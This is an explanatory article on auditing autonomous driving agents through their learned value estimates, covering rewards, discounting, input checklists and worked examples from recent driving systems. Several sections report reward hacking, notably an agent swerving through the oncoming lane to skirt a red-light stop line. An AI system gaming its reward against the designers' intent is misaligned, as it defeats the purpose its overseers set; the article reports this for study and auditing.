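# Using learned value estimates to audit what autonomous driving agents have learned

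## What a value estimate is and how it can reveal what a driving agent has learned

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to earn higher scores. Developers use it to train autonomous driving agents, mostly in simulation because the agents make mistakes as they learn. Besides the part that steers and brakes, many of these agents have a second learned part, the critic, which estimates how well the drive will go from the present scene onward. Engineers build the critic to help with training, but an auditor can also use it to inspect the agent, by showing the critic a scene and reading its estimate before anything happens on the road.

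### An agent approaching a crossing

A simulated car is 50 metres from a pedestrian crossing and travelling towards it at 10 metres per second. Ten times a second, the agent driving the car receives a description of the scene: the road layout, the colour of the traffic light, its own speed, and the positions and speeds of nearby road users. It outputs an action, which is a choice of acceleration and steering. The simulator then advances the scene by a tenth of a second and returns a single number called the reward. The part of the agent that turns scenes into actions is its policy, and the car the agent drives is the ego vehicle.

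Developers use the reward to specify what they want the agent to do. *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire et al., 2025), an open framework for training driving agents, uses a reward simple enough for this example. The agent loses 1 point for colliding, leaving the road or running a red light, and any of these ends the drive. It loses 0.6 for each step off its route and gains 0.2 for each step that makes progress.

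An agent trained to maximize only the next reward would drive badly, so training aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counted less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the drive has eight seconds, or 80 steps, left. A car that gets through the crossing and makes progress at every step collects a return of about 11.05. A car that makes the same progress for five seconds and then hits a pedestrian collects about 7.3. Only 0.6 of that 3.75-point gap comes from the collision penalty, and the rest is reward for progress that the car can no longer make because the drive is over.

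### State values and action values

At 50 metres nobody knows which of these drives will follow. The state value V(s) is therefore an average over the possible futures of scene s, weighted by how likely each one is if the agent goes on driving as it does. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, define it in the same way. In symbols:

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\;\big|\;\text{scene } s,\ \text{then policy } \pi\,\big]$$

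Here r₀ is the reward for the coming step, r₁ is the reward for the step after it, and so on. The policy is π, and E stands for the average. If one approach in ten ends in the collision above and the other nine go smoothly, the value of the scene is 0.9 × 11.05 + 0.1 × 7.3, or about 10.7.

The action value Q(s, a) is the average return the agent gets if it takes action a in state s and then drives as usual.

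$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\;\big|\;\text{scene } s,\ \text{action } a,\ \text{then policy } \pi\,\big]$$

At the crossing, braking and accelerating each have an action value (Q). The state value (V) is the average of these, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. Subtracting V from Q gives an action's advantage, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a comparison of approaches to autonomous driving, describes as how much better or worse the action is than the average action in that scene.

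Both formulas describe true averages, which nobody can compute exactly for real traffic. The critic is a neural network that approximates these averages, and its output, the value estimate, can be wrong.

### How a critic learns

No human labels scenes as safe or dangerous for the critic. It learns from the agent's own driving, in a loop.

1. The agent drives with its current policy, and the training program stores each scene, action and reward, along with the scene that came next.
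2. For a stored scene s, the critic outputs V(s). The program works out a target from what happened one step later: the reward r, plus γ times the critic's own estimate for the next scene s′.
3. The program adjusts the network slightly so that V(s) moves towards r + γV(s′). The difference between the two is the temporal-difference error.
4. If the step ended the drive, for example in a collision, there is no next scene to add, and the target is the reward alone.

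Early in training, then, a collision lowers the estimate only for the scene just before impact. On later passes, that low estimate enters the target for the scene a tenth of a second earlier, and the effect spreads back step by step until the estimate 50 metres before impact also falls somewhat. Practical systems speed this up by blending targets that look one step, two steps and many steps ahead.

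Simulated drives also stop simply because time runs out. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), a simulator and training system from Applied Intuition, cuts each drive off after 25.6 seconds. It then uses the critic's estimate for the final scene to stand in for the rest of the drive, so that the agent does not lose points merely for surviving to the end.

Training makes an action more likely when it leads to a better result than the critic estimated, and less likely when the result is worse. A critic that ignored pedestrians would therefore train the policy poorly on how to drive around them. Naderi and colleagues argue that a critic must form an implicit model of how its world works to be effective. If so, training pushes critics toward such a model, but it doesn't guarantee that a given critic has learned a given fact, so an auditor has to test for it.

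### What the number depends on

The same scene can have quite different values for two agents, or for one agent at two stages of training. The estimate depends on the reward, the agent's own later behaviour, the scenes it trained on, and the discount factor.

A value estimate leaves out whatever the reward leaves out. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, gave their agents no penalty for crossing the line at a stop sign. When they reviewed recordings of 117 stop-sign violations, they found that the agent stopped at such signs only when another vehicle was approaching. An accurate critic for this agent should not rate an empty junction lower because it has a stop sign. Some systems also vary the reward from one simulated driver to the next. Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, a driving system from the research lab valeo.ai, draw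 the basic collision penalty for each driver at random between 0 and 3 and feed that number to the network as an input. The value of a scene therefore depends on how heavily the driver is penalized for collisions.

V depends on the agent's later behaviour because it averages over what this agent will do, good or bad. At the same speed, the same pedestrian on the crossing lowers V slightly if the agent is going to brake in time and much more if it is not.

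The critic fits its estimates only to situations that came up in training, so the choice of training scenes matters. Wu and colleagues fill their maps with jaywalkers, crashed vehicles and construction zones, which recorded driving seldom contains. A critic trained without jaywalkers would still return a value for a scene with one in it, and a reader couldn't tell from the number that it was a guess.

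The discount factor is the easiest of the four to check, since it takes only arithmetic. At ten decisions a second, a hazard five seconds away is fifty steps ahead. Its weight in the estimate is 0.99^50, or 0.61, with γ = 0.99, but only 0.08 with γ = 0.95. In the crossing example, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 shrinks the gap between the safe drive and the fatal one from 3.75 points to 0.32, or from about a third of the safe drive's return to about a twelfth. An auditor could easily mistake so small a drop for noise and conclude that the agent had overlooked the pedestrian, when the discount had given the pedestrian very little weight at that distance.

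The horizon in seconds also depends on the length of a step, because discounting applies per step rather than per second. The agent in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) has a very long horizon because it decides only about three times a second and uses γ = 0.999.

| Discount factor γ | Time per step | Weight of a reward 5 s ahead | Weight of a reward 10 s ahead | Where it occurs |
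|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.1 s | 0.08 | 0.006 | for comparison |
| 0.99 | 0.1 s | 0.61 | 0.37 | Wu and colleagues; Charraut and colleagues |
| 0.999 | 0.1 s | 0.95 | 0.90 | Yin and colleagues, training in recorded traffic |
| 0.999 | 0.3 s | 0.98 | 0.97 | Yin and colleagues, main training; Rowe and colleagues |

So with the settings these recent systems use, a hazard five seconds away should affect the value estimate. The drawback of a long horizon is that the estimate combines the effect of the pedestrian at the crossing with the effects of everything else that might happen within that horizon. With γ = 0.999 and steps of 0.1 seconds, rewards keep a substantial weight for well over a minute.

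### Which driving agents have a critic

An agent has a critic if its training algorithm needs one, as the common reinforcement learning algorithms do. DQN (deep Q-network) learns a value for each action on a short list and takes the action with the highest value, so the critic is in effect the whole agent. A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a policy and a state-value critic side by side. PPO (proximal policy optimization) does the same but limits how far one update can move the policy, which makes training more stable. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* attributes PPO's wide use in the driving simulator CARLA to this stability. SAC (soft actor-critic) learns action values for continuous controls such as steering angle. It also adds a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied, and its value estimates include that bonus.

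Agents trained purely by imitation have no critic. Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation, trains a network to copy what human drivers did in recorded scenes. It uses no reward, so there is no return for a critic to estimate. An auditor can still obtain value estimates for such an agent by choosing a reward, letting the agent drive in simulation, and training a separate network to predict the agent's returns. This network learns what tends to happen to the agent in a given scene, as measured by the auditor's chosen reward. If its estimate falls when a pedestrian steps out, that shows the new network has learned to recognise the hazard, but the agent itself may not have.

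Large driving agents are now often trained with critics, largely because of self-play. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that in self-play, every vehicle in a scene draws its actions from one shared policy, which is updated using the experience of all the vehicles. The method needs a reward and a lot of computing power but no human demonstrations, and it usually uses PPO. Yin and colleagues trained their agent on 5 million hours of simulated driving using 260 graphics processors, with a critic that estimates V throughout. Wu and colleagues used a compact network of about 3.5 million parameters, in which the policy and the critic share most of their layers. Their agent scored 94.19 out of 100 on a standard test of urban driving in scenes from the nuPlan dataset, higher than every rule-based, imitation-learning and reinforcement-learning planner in their comparison.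 Sisask and colleagues trained two smaller networks, each with about 600,000 parameters and a critic output, and gave one of them the equivalent of 630 years of driving experience. *Pictura* (2026) extends self-play with PPO to agents that drive from rendered camera views.

PPO does not depend on self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) uses PPO to train one version of its agent that controls only the ego vehicle and another that also controls up to ten other vehicles, and finds their average performance comparable.

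An agent trained with a critic may not have one when it is finished. Rowe and colleagues use PPO, including its critic, only to train a "teacher" that reads exact positions from the simulator. A second network, which works from camera images, then learns to copy the teacher's driving. The training objectives they list for this student cover planned paths, actions and the ranking of candidate paths, but not value. An auditor who received only the student would be in the same position as with an imitator. Yin and colleagues instead froze the part of the network that computes actions and values and trained a new image-processing part to feed it. One of the training objectives was to match the new value estimates to the old ones, and the resulting agent can still estimate value from a camera image.

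### From an estimate to a suspicion

An auditor can test whether an agent has learned a hazard by comparing the critic's value estimates for two versions of the same crossing. In the first, the kerb is empty. In the second, a pedestrian is stepping into the lane at a distance where the car can barely stop. If the agent has learned that people in the road lead to collisions and that collisions reduce reward, the estimate should be lower for the second version. If the estimate doesn't change, the agent may not have learned the hazard, though there are other possible explanations, such as that the agent reliably brakes in time.

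Naderi and colleagues tested a critic in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional survival game, by changing one element of a scene, holding the rest fixed, and comparing the critic's value estimates. The main precedent in driving is an older paper, *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), in which Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal generated scenes that a simulated driver rated as low in value and noticed that none showed an imminent collision with a pedestrian.

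Among the other tools for looking inside a network, the best known are saliency maps and attention maps. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affect the network's output, and an attention map shows which parts of the input the network weights most heavily. At the crossing, either map might highlight the pedestrian, which would show that the pedestrian influenced the computation but not how. The network might be using the pedestrian as a reason to brake, or as a landmark for finding the edge of the road. A value estimate gives the direction and size of the influence in units of reward, but it does not show where in the image the influence comes from.

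Saliency maps have also proved unreliable as evidence. Rupprecht and colleagues cite work in which such methods produced believable maps even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A saliency map can also only highlight parts of an existing image, so if no test image contains a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, no map will show one.

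## Checking what the reward and the inputs let the agent learn

When a value estimate stays the same after a pedestrian steps into the road, the cause may lie outside the critic. The agent's inputs may not include pedestrians, its reward may not penalize hitting them, or its training may not have included any. An auditor can check all three in the agent's documentation and code before examining the value estimates.

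The first step of an audit is therefore to list every object, signal and rule of interest and ask the same questions about each:

- Can the agent observe it?
- Does the reward depend on it?
- Did training contain it?

If the agent cannot observe an item, the audit of that item can stop, because two scenes that give the network identical inputs get identical values, however different they look to a person. If the reward does not depend on the item, it does not directly train the critic to respond to it, although the estimate may still change because the item tends to occur together with something that does affect reward. If training never contained the item, the estimate is a guess, as with the jaywalkers in the previous section.

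The table applies these questions to the agents that Sisask and colleagues trained on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy them.

| Item | Can the agent observe it? | Does the reward depend on it? | Did training contain it? | What to expect from an accurate critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lights | Yes, as a coloured stop line | Yes, but only if the car touches the red line | Yes, though all lights were off in half of the drives | Lower value for crossing the line, not for going round it |
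| Stop signs | Yes, as a line that also stands for yield signs | No | Yes | No response to the sign itself |
| Pedestrians | Yes, as a small box with no label | Nothing for yielding, and the listed collision penalty mentions only vehicles | Yes, crossing on fixed paths | Lower value if collisions with pedestrians count, little response to a person waiting |
| Other vehicles | Yes: position, heading, speed and size | Yes, through a collision penalty that grows with speed | Yes, with the agent's own policy driving the moving ones | Lower value when a crash is likely, assuming the other driver cooperates |

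The last column is a prediction, since Sisask and colleagues watched their agents drive but did not report the critic's estimates. The entry on pedestrians also leaves open whether hitting a pedestrian triggers the vehicle collision penalty, which an auditor would have to check in the simulator's code.

### What reaches the network

The Tartu agent receives the positions and speeds of the 63 nearest objects and the positions of the 200 nearest road elements, all within 100 metres. The objects carry no class label, because the perception software on the team's real vehicle doesn't distinguish pedestrians from vehicles, so the network has to infer from an object's size and speed that it is a pedestrian. It has much less information to identify a person waiting at the kerb, who appears as a small stationary box, than a person crossing the road, whose box moves at walking pace.

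The agent's behaviour fits this, at least loosely. Sisask and colleagues built 64 scenes with a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk, and the agent stopped in 39% of them. When they made the pedestrian walk, the agent stopped in 14% of the scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and passed in front in 15%. The missing label could explain why the agent so often didn't stop for waiting pedestrians, but so could the reward, which gives nothing for letting someone cross. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

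In the driving simulator CARLA, the outline supplied for a light pole extends over the lane, so the team left poles out of the agent's inputs, and the agent occasionally drove into them. A critic using those inputs could not have valued a scene lower for containing a pole.

A limit on the number of inputs can also hide an object completely. Agents in V-Max, the training framework from Charraut and colleagues, receive only the eight nearest objects and the five nearest traffic lights. If eight parked cars are closer than a pedestrian, the input leaves out the pedestrian. An auditor who adds a pedestrian to a scene should therefore confirm that the network's input changed.

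An agent may also get information about a traffic light from the route it is given. Many driving simulators replay recorded human drives, and a designer might use the human's path as the agent's route. Charraut and colleagues point out that if the human stopped at a red light, the recorded path ends just before the light. An agent could then learn to stop where the path ends without using the colour of the light. They avoid this by building routes from the lanes on the map.

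### What training contained

The simulator's features partly determine what training contained. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of driving tests built on PufferDrive, the simulator that the Tartu team also used and extended. The paper's version does not yet have traffic lights or stop signs, so a critic trained in it has no experience of red lights. Its pedestrians and cyclists replay recorded movements, so a pedestrian never hesitates or steps back because of the agent's car.

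The behaviour of other road users matters as much as their presence. The agent that Rupprecht and colleagues audited in 2019, for example, trained among what they called "reasonable pedestrians". In self-play, copies of the agent drive the other vehicles. Distelzweig and colleagues trained agents this way and counted the collisions that were the agent's fault. With a simple reward, the rate was close to zero when copies of the agent drove the other cars, but about ten times higher when a standard car-following formula drove them. This higher rate didn't fall steadily over 100 billion steps of training.

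A critic learns from the same drives as the agent. If the other drivers always brake when the agent pulls out, the critic learns to give pulling out a high value, which is correct for that traffic. In a scene where the other driver won't brake, its estimate is likely to be too high. The Tartu agents' results suggest a similar dependence on how other drivers behave. In 63 test scenes where a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road were heading for a collision, the two never crashed, but both were running the same policy, and the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes.

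Where the training data was recorded matters too. An agent that Charraut and colleagues trained on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded American traffic, completed 97.3% of that dataset's test scenes without a collision, a red-light violation or leaving the road. It completed 87.7% of scenes from nuPlan, another traffic dataset. An agent trained only on nuPlan had a larger drop, from 95.3% on nuPlan's scenes to 76.8% on Waymo's. Both datasets contain all the basic ingredients of traffic, so an auditor learns little from confirming that training included vehicles without also asking which vehicles, and on what roads.

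### Stop signs without a reward

The Tartu agents receive no penalty at stop signs. The team's map uses the same kind of line for stop signs and yield signs, and since yield signs are far more common in Tartu, the team treated every such line as a yield sign. They also had no general algorithm for deciding whether a vehicle had yielded, so they could not easily reward yielding either.

CARLA does count a failure to stop at a stop sign as a violation. Sisask and colleagues sorted the 117 violations they watched as follows:

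- In 62% there was no other vehicle at the junction, or none that the agent needed to deal with.
- In 24% the agent did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
- In 14% the agent failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

For an audit, these are different kinds of failure. The reward fully explains the 62%. Stopping at an empty junction only delays the next reward, so an accurate critic should rate driving on higher. The 24% are similar, since the agent yielded but had no reason to do so at the sign. The 14%, about 16 cases, are the ones worth investigating through the critic, because the reward does penalize collisions. In those cases the agent may have misjudged the danger or expected the other driver to brake.

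The team also repeated the 63 main-road scenes with the stop lines hidden from the agent. This changed which vehicle gave way in only one scene. In that scene, the vehicle behind the line started to yield when the line was hidden, the opposite of what a driver who used the line would do. The stop lines were in the agent's inputs and on the training map, but the reward didn't depend on them, and the team found no sign in its tests that the policy used them.

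### Learning the penalty instead of the rule

The agent in Tartu ran red lights even though its reward included a red-light penalty, because a reward can only contain a measurable stand-in for a rule. The rule is to stay out of the junction while the light is red, but the penalty applies when the car's outline touches a red stop line. In most scenes the two coincide, so an agent trained on the penalty looks as if it had learned the rule.

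Sisask and colleagues examined 110 red-light violations in CARLA and found that about 84% came from a mismatch between the training reward and CARLA's definition of a violation. In these cases, the agent had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. The training reward did not penalize this, but CARLA counts a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction by then, so the agent had no way to learn CARLA's definition.

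In the other 16%, about 18 cases, the agent moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the stop line and went through the junction. The line spans only the lane that enters the junction, so driving around it avoids the penalty. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

The crossing example from the previous section can show that an accurate critic would rate this manoeuvre as good. The reward there is 0.2 for each step of progress, γ is 0.99, and the drive has eight seconds left. Suppose the car is at a light that will stay red for another five seconds, the penalty applies only to crossing a line across the car's own lane, and there is no penalty for leaving the route.

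| What the car does | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Waits five seconds, then drives on | 3.15 |
| Drives over the red line, which costs 1 point and ends the drive | −1.00 |
| Goes round the line through the oncoming lane, with no risk of a crash | 11.05 |
| Goes round the line, with a 1 in 10 chance of a crash after one second | 10.05 |

Even with a 10% chance of a head-on crash, going round the line is worth more than three times as much as waiting. It remains worth more until the chance of a crash reaches about 79%. The short drive exaggerates how much reward the agent loses by waiting, but with no time limit the break-even point would still be about 42%. These figures come from an invented example and don't measure the risks the Tartu agent took, but they show that a plausible reward can give a crash little weight relative to lost progress.

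An auditor who finds an unexpectedly high value for a car in the oncoming lane at a red light might conclude that the critic is inaccurate, when the critic is accurate and the reward is flawed. An easier mistake to make is to test the critic only on cars crossing the line in their own lane. The estimate will fall each time, so the agent will appear to have learned to stop at red lights. To tell whether the agent has learned the rule or only the penalty, the auditor needs scenes where the two differ, such as a red light with a free oncoming lane. Edits of lights and lanes, covered in a later section, can produce such scenes.

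An agent will not necessarily use a loophole. Gigaflow, the earlier self-play system whose recipe the Tartu team followed, ran almost no red lights on the same CARLA tests, even though, as far as the team could tell, it modelled traffic lights and the penalty for running them in much the same way. The team cannot explain the difference.

Distance-based penalties have a similar weakness. Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, first penalized their agent for failing to brake within a set distance of a red light or an occupied crossing. The agent stopped too early when this distance was long, but when it was shorter, the agent found ways to avoid the penalty and learned to break the rule. They replaced the penalty with a virtual vehicle of zero length, which appears at the stop line whenever the light is yellow or red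 or someone is crossing, so the agent can stop as it would behind a real car.

That fixed the driving, but it can mislead an auditor. The agent now has two cues for a red light, the colour and the virtual vehicle, and it may rely entirely on the vehicle. If so, changing only the colour in a test scene would barely change the estimate, even though the agent stops reliably in normal use.

### Adding an input, then adding a reward

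Comparing agents that differ in only one input or one part of the reward is the most direct way to see what that input or part contributes. *DriveZero*, a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, makes this comparison for traffic lights, using a smaller training setup than for its main results. It tests the agents on six variants of the nuPlan benchmark, which scores driving from 0 to 100. The variants cover three sets of scenes, each with traffic that reacts to the agent and with traffic that replays a recording.

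The team first trained one agent with traffic-light colours as an input and one without. Neither agent's reward included a penalty for running a red light. The agent with the colours scored higher on all six variants, by between 0.29 and 1.86 points. Since nuPlan's score ignores red-light violations, the gain must have come from something other than running fewer red lights. The colours probably helped the agent predict traffic, because in recorded scenes a red light for the agent often means that cars are about to cross in front of it.

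A critic's value estimate could fall at a red light even if the reward has no red-light penalty, because a red light makes a collision more likely. An auditor who saw the fall might conclude that the agent had learned to obey red lights, a rule it had no reason to learn. This could happen with the main DriveZero agent, because its inputs include the lights and its reward has no term for them. An empty junction is a better test of the rule, because a red light there predicts little cross traffic.

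The team then added a reward for obeying red lights. The violation rate, counted only in scenes where the human driver had obeyed the light, fell from 3.88% to 2.03%. All six benchmark scores also fell, by between 1.21 and 3.14 points, so an engineer who looked only at the scores would have rejected the agent that ran fewer red lights.

| | Without the red-light reward | With the red-light reward |
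|---|---|---|
| Red-light violations | 3.88% | 2.03% |
| Main validation scenes, replayed / reactive traffic | 94.29 / 93.19 | 93.08 / 91.35 |
| Hard scenes, replayed / reactive traffic | 84.85 / 85.65 | 81.71 / 82.96 |
| Random scenes, replayed / reactive traffic | 93.79 / 93.09 | 92.36 / 91.79 |

The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. An agent with light colours and no red-light reward appears in both comparisons, but it scores 88.35 on the hard scenes with replayed traffic in one and 84.85 in the other. That 3.5-point gap is larger than any change the team attributes to the reward. The reward also left about half of the violations in place, so an agent may only partly learn an item that passes all the checks in the list.

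Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, trained a model that takes a camera image and text and outputs throttle and steering. They first trained it to imitate expert demonstrations, then rewarded it for obeying selected parts of the British Highway Code on speed, following distance and priority for other road users. In the best version, the second stage raised the share of rule checks it passed from 92.9% to 97.6%. The model has no critic. They tested its choices on recorded scenes without letting it drive, so the result concerns single actions.

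Their reward also doesn't fully enforce the rule that the car should give way to pedestrians. The automatic check tests whether the chosen action starts the required braking, but not whether the car goes on to stop. A separate vision model detects pedestrians, and if it misses one, the rule isn't applied and the reward doesn't account for that pedestrian.

### Similar accuracy under different rewards

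Test results alone would not reveal most of these differences. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared three V-Max agents with the same network design and training data but different rewards. In the formulas below, each named event counts as 1 in a step where it happens and 0 otherwise.

$$r_{\text{basic}}=-\text{collision}-\text{off-road}-\text{red light}$$

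$$r_{\text{minimal}}=r_{\text{basic}}-0.2\,\text{off-route}+0.2\,\text{progress}$$

$$r_{\text{complete}}=r_{\text{minimal}}+0.2\,\text{comfort}-0.1\,\text{speeding}-0.2\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{\text{TTC}}{1.5}\right)$$

TTC (time to collision) is the number of seconds until the car would hit something if nobody changed speed or direction. The last term penalizes the agent when TTC drops below 1.5 seconds, and the penalty reaches 0.2 points per step at the moment of impact. Only the complete reward penalizes a near miss. Under the others, a car that passes within centimetres of a cyclist receives no penalty, and an accurate critic would lower its estimate only to the extent that the situation might lead to a crash.

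| Reward | Scenes completed without a violation | Share of attention on the route | Scenes used to measure attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96.7% | 7.1% | 3 |
| Minimal | 97.3% | 33.5% | 50 |
| Complete | 97.4% | 16.4% | 50 |

The agents are almost equally accurate, with differences about as large as the variation between training runs. The weights in their attention maps differ much more. The agent with no reward for following a route gave the route the least weight, as an auditor using the checklist would expect.

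The figure for the basic agent is weak evidence because it comes from only three scenes and 157 time steps, and the agent crashed in two of the three. The comparison also appears to use one trained network per reward, so some of the difference could be chance. Attention also differs from value because it doesn't give the direction of an influence, and Benabdelouahad and colleagues avoid claiming that it explains the agents' decisions. The obvious follow-up would be to move the route and compare the critics' estimates.

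Changing the reward also changes how the agent drives, though this only shows if the test measures the right thing. Charraut and colleagues report that an agent trained on the basic reward covered only 79% of the distance that the human driver covered in the same scenes, while one trained with the route and progress terms covered 165%. Adding a term to the reward doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the intended behaviour. A third agent, whose reward included a large bonus for comfort and an incentive for speed, had the lowest comfort score of the three, 35 out of 100, against 57 for the agent whose reward had no comfort term. Charraut and colleagues suggest that the incentive for speed outweighed the comfort bonus.

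An auditor should take the reward from the code that trained the agent, because published versions can differ. The attention study gives the penalty for leaving the route as 0.2, while Charraut and colleagues, who supplied the minimal agent, give it as 0.6. The Tartu agents, like the one that Yin and colleagues trained, receive the size of their own penalties as an input, so an auditor must set those sizes before interpreting the critic's estimates. With the red-light penalty set to zero, an accurate critic should predict no penalty for running a red light.

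### How far a checklist can go

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the best-known attempt to make such checks systematic, sets out eight sanity checks for driving rewards and applies them to 19 published studies. It finds several kinds of flaw that recur across the studies. One check is whether the reward encourages unwanted behaviour. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that driving is too complex for anyone to verify this by hand, and proposes automatically generating critical scenes as a starting point.

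The Tartu loophole supports that argument. It could have been predicted from the simulator's definitions, because the penalty was for touching a line and the line stopped at the edge of the lane. The team describes finding the loophole by inspecting violations after the agent had trained.

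## Choosing which estimate to read

An auditor has to decide which estimate to read before running the critic on any scenes. Some critics estimate the state value V, others estimate the action values Q, and some driving systems add a separate estimate of collision risk. A pedestrian in the scene can move one of these estimates across most of its range while barely changing another.

| Reading | Question it answers | Agents that supply it | Usual drawing |
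|---|---|---|---|
| State value, V(s) | How well will the drive go if the agent drives as usual? | Those trained with PPO or A2C | Curve over time, or map over positions and speeds |
| Value of one action, Q(s, a) | How well will it go if the car does this first? | Those trained with DQN or SAC | Sweep over steering angles |
| Action gap: highest minus lowest Q | How much depends on the choice made now? | Any agent with action values | Curve over time, or ranking of scenes |
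| Risk estimate | How likely is a collision in the next few seconds? | Those with a collision predictor, which developers can add after training | Curve over time with an alarm threshold |

The second and third readings also work for an agent that has only state values. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, point out that a simulator can carry out each action for one step. The reward for that step plus γ times V for the resulting scene estimates the action's value.

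### State values as curves and maps

The simplest plot shows V over the course of a drive, where a dip marks when the agent's prospects got worse. A value map shows how V would change if the car were somewhere else in the same scene. To make one, the auditor moves the ego vehicle across a grid of positions, keeping everything else fixed, and colours each position by its value. Repeating this for several speeds and headings gives a set of maps.

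In *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021) drew such maps while training a camera-based agent for the CARLA simulator. For each recorded moment, they computed 184,320 values, covering a grid of 96 by 96 positions, four speeds up to 8 metres per second and five headings. They also separately drew the action values at the car's actual position, with one cell for braking and 27 for combinations of steering and throttle.

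These maps are a useful example of how to draw value estimates, but they do not show what an agent has learned. Chen and colleagues calculated the values directly from recorded traffic, working backwards in time and assuming that other road users never react to the ego vehicle, and only then used them to train the agent. A low-value patch therefore reflects the reward and the recording. The values also cover only the next 1.25 seconds, which is 10 metres at the highest speed. The reward has no explicit collision penalty, but it does give the ego vehicle credit for standing still at red lights and close to other road users.

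An auditor can draw the same kind of map with a learned critic, but the estimates in many cells will be unreliable. In some cells, the car is sideways across a kerb or facing oncoming traffic, and the agent may never have been in those situations during training.

### Why an ordinary value near a pedestrian is ambiguous

Suppose that V is about the same with a pedestrian in the road as without one. There are at least four possible explanations:

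- The agent does not register the pedestrian.
- The agent expects to avoid the collision.
- The reward ignores the collision.
- The collision is so far ahead that the discount factor gives it almost no weight.

The resulting numbers can be close. In an invented example, the agent earns 1 point for each step in which it progresses, γ is 0.95, and a collision subtracts 20 points and ends the drive. A clear road is then worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20.

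Now put a pedestrian in the lane ten steps ahead. A careful agent makes progress for ten steps, waits for five while the pedestrian crosses, and drives on. It loses only the reward for the five steps of waiting:

$$V_{\text{careful}}=20-\gamma^{10}(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4)\approx 17.3$$

An unaware agent makes progress for ten steps and then hits the pedestrian:

$$V_{\text{unaware}}=(1+\gamma+\cdots+\gamma^{9})-20\,\gamma^{10}\approx 8.03-11.97\approx -3.9$$

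That is the true value for the unaware agent. If the agent's critic has not learned about pedestrians either, its estimate is 20, the same as for a clear road. This error can persist through training only if such collisions were rare, because each one would have lowered the estimate.

The agent that is about to hit someone therefore gets a higher estimate than the agent that will stop. Values in this example go down to −20, so a search for the scenes with the lowest estimates would miss both agents.

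The other two explanations also produce values close to 20. If the reward ignores collisions and the drive continues after one, the true value is exactly 20. If a collision carries no penalty but still ends the drive, the value is 8.0, so a missing penalty alone does not keep the value near 20. If the pedestrian is 100 steps away, the true value is 19.8 even for an agent that is certain to hit them.

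Plotting the value estimate over time resolves part of the ambiguity. With an accurate critic, the careful agent's value falls gradually to 15.5 as the car reaches the crossing, then rises back to 20 while it waits. The unaware agent's estimate stays at 20 until the impact. But the estimate would also stay flat if the reward ignored collisions, so the auditor needs another reading to tell the two cases apart.

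### Sweeping over steering angles

Action values let the auditor see what value the critic assigns to a mistake that the agent would not normally make. The auditor holds the scene fixed, feeds the critic a range of actions, and plots the value of each.

In the main driving example, *FastRLAP*, Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues (2023) trained a one-tenth-scale car to race around real courses from camera images, with less than 20 minutes of practice on some of them. To find out whether the agent was using the images or had memorized a sequence of steering commands, they took sample images from an outdoor course around a building, fed the critic many steering angles for each image, and drew every angle as a coloured path over the image.

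Paths that would hit an obstacle had very low values. In one image, the critic gave a left turn a higher value than the shorter route on the right, which led through tall grass. The reward increases with speed towards the next checkpoint and penalizes collisions and getting stuck. It has no term for grass, so the critic had apparently learned that grass slows the car down.

The evidence is a few pictures, though, with no count of how often the critic ranked the steering angles sensibly. The drawings can also mislead, because each path looks as if the car holds one steering angle for some distance. An action value fixes only the first step, which lasts a tenth of a second for this car. The car's software also limits how far the steering can change in one step, so a wide sweep may include angles that the agent could not have chosen at that moment, and the critic would have had little training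 on them.

### When the action gap is large

In the crossing example, the last chance to brake comes three steps before impact. If the careful agent has not slowed down by then, braking forfeits the next five steps of reward and is worth 15.5. Continuing makes the collision unavoidable and is worth −14.3. The action gap is 29.8, larger than the value of a clear road.

Ten steps before impact, the gap is only 0.9, because the careful agent can correct a wrong action at the next step. It loses nothing by continuing for one step, and about one step of progress by braking too early.

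| Distance | Action | Careful agent | Unaware agent, true value | Unaware agent, critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | Go on | 17.3 | −3.9 | 20.0 |
| 10 steps | Brake | 16.4 | −3.8 | 19.0 |
| 3 steps | Go on | −14.3 | −14.3 | 20.0 |
| 3 steps | Brake | 15.5 | −13.6 | 19.0 |

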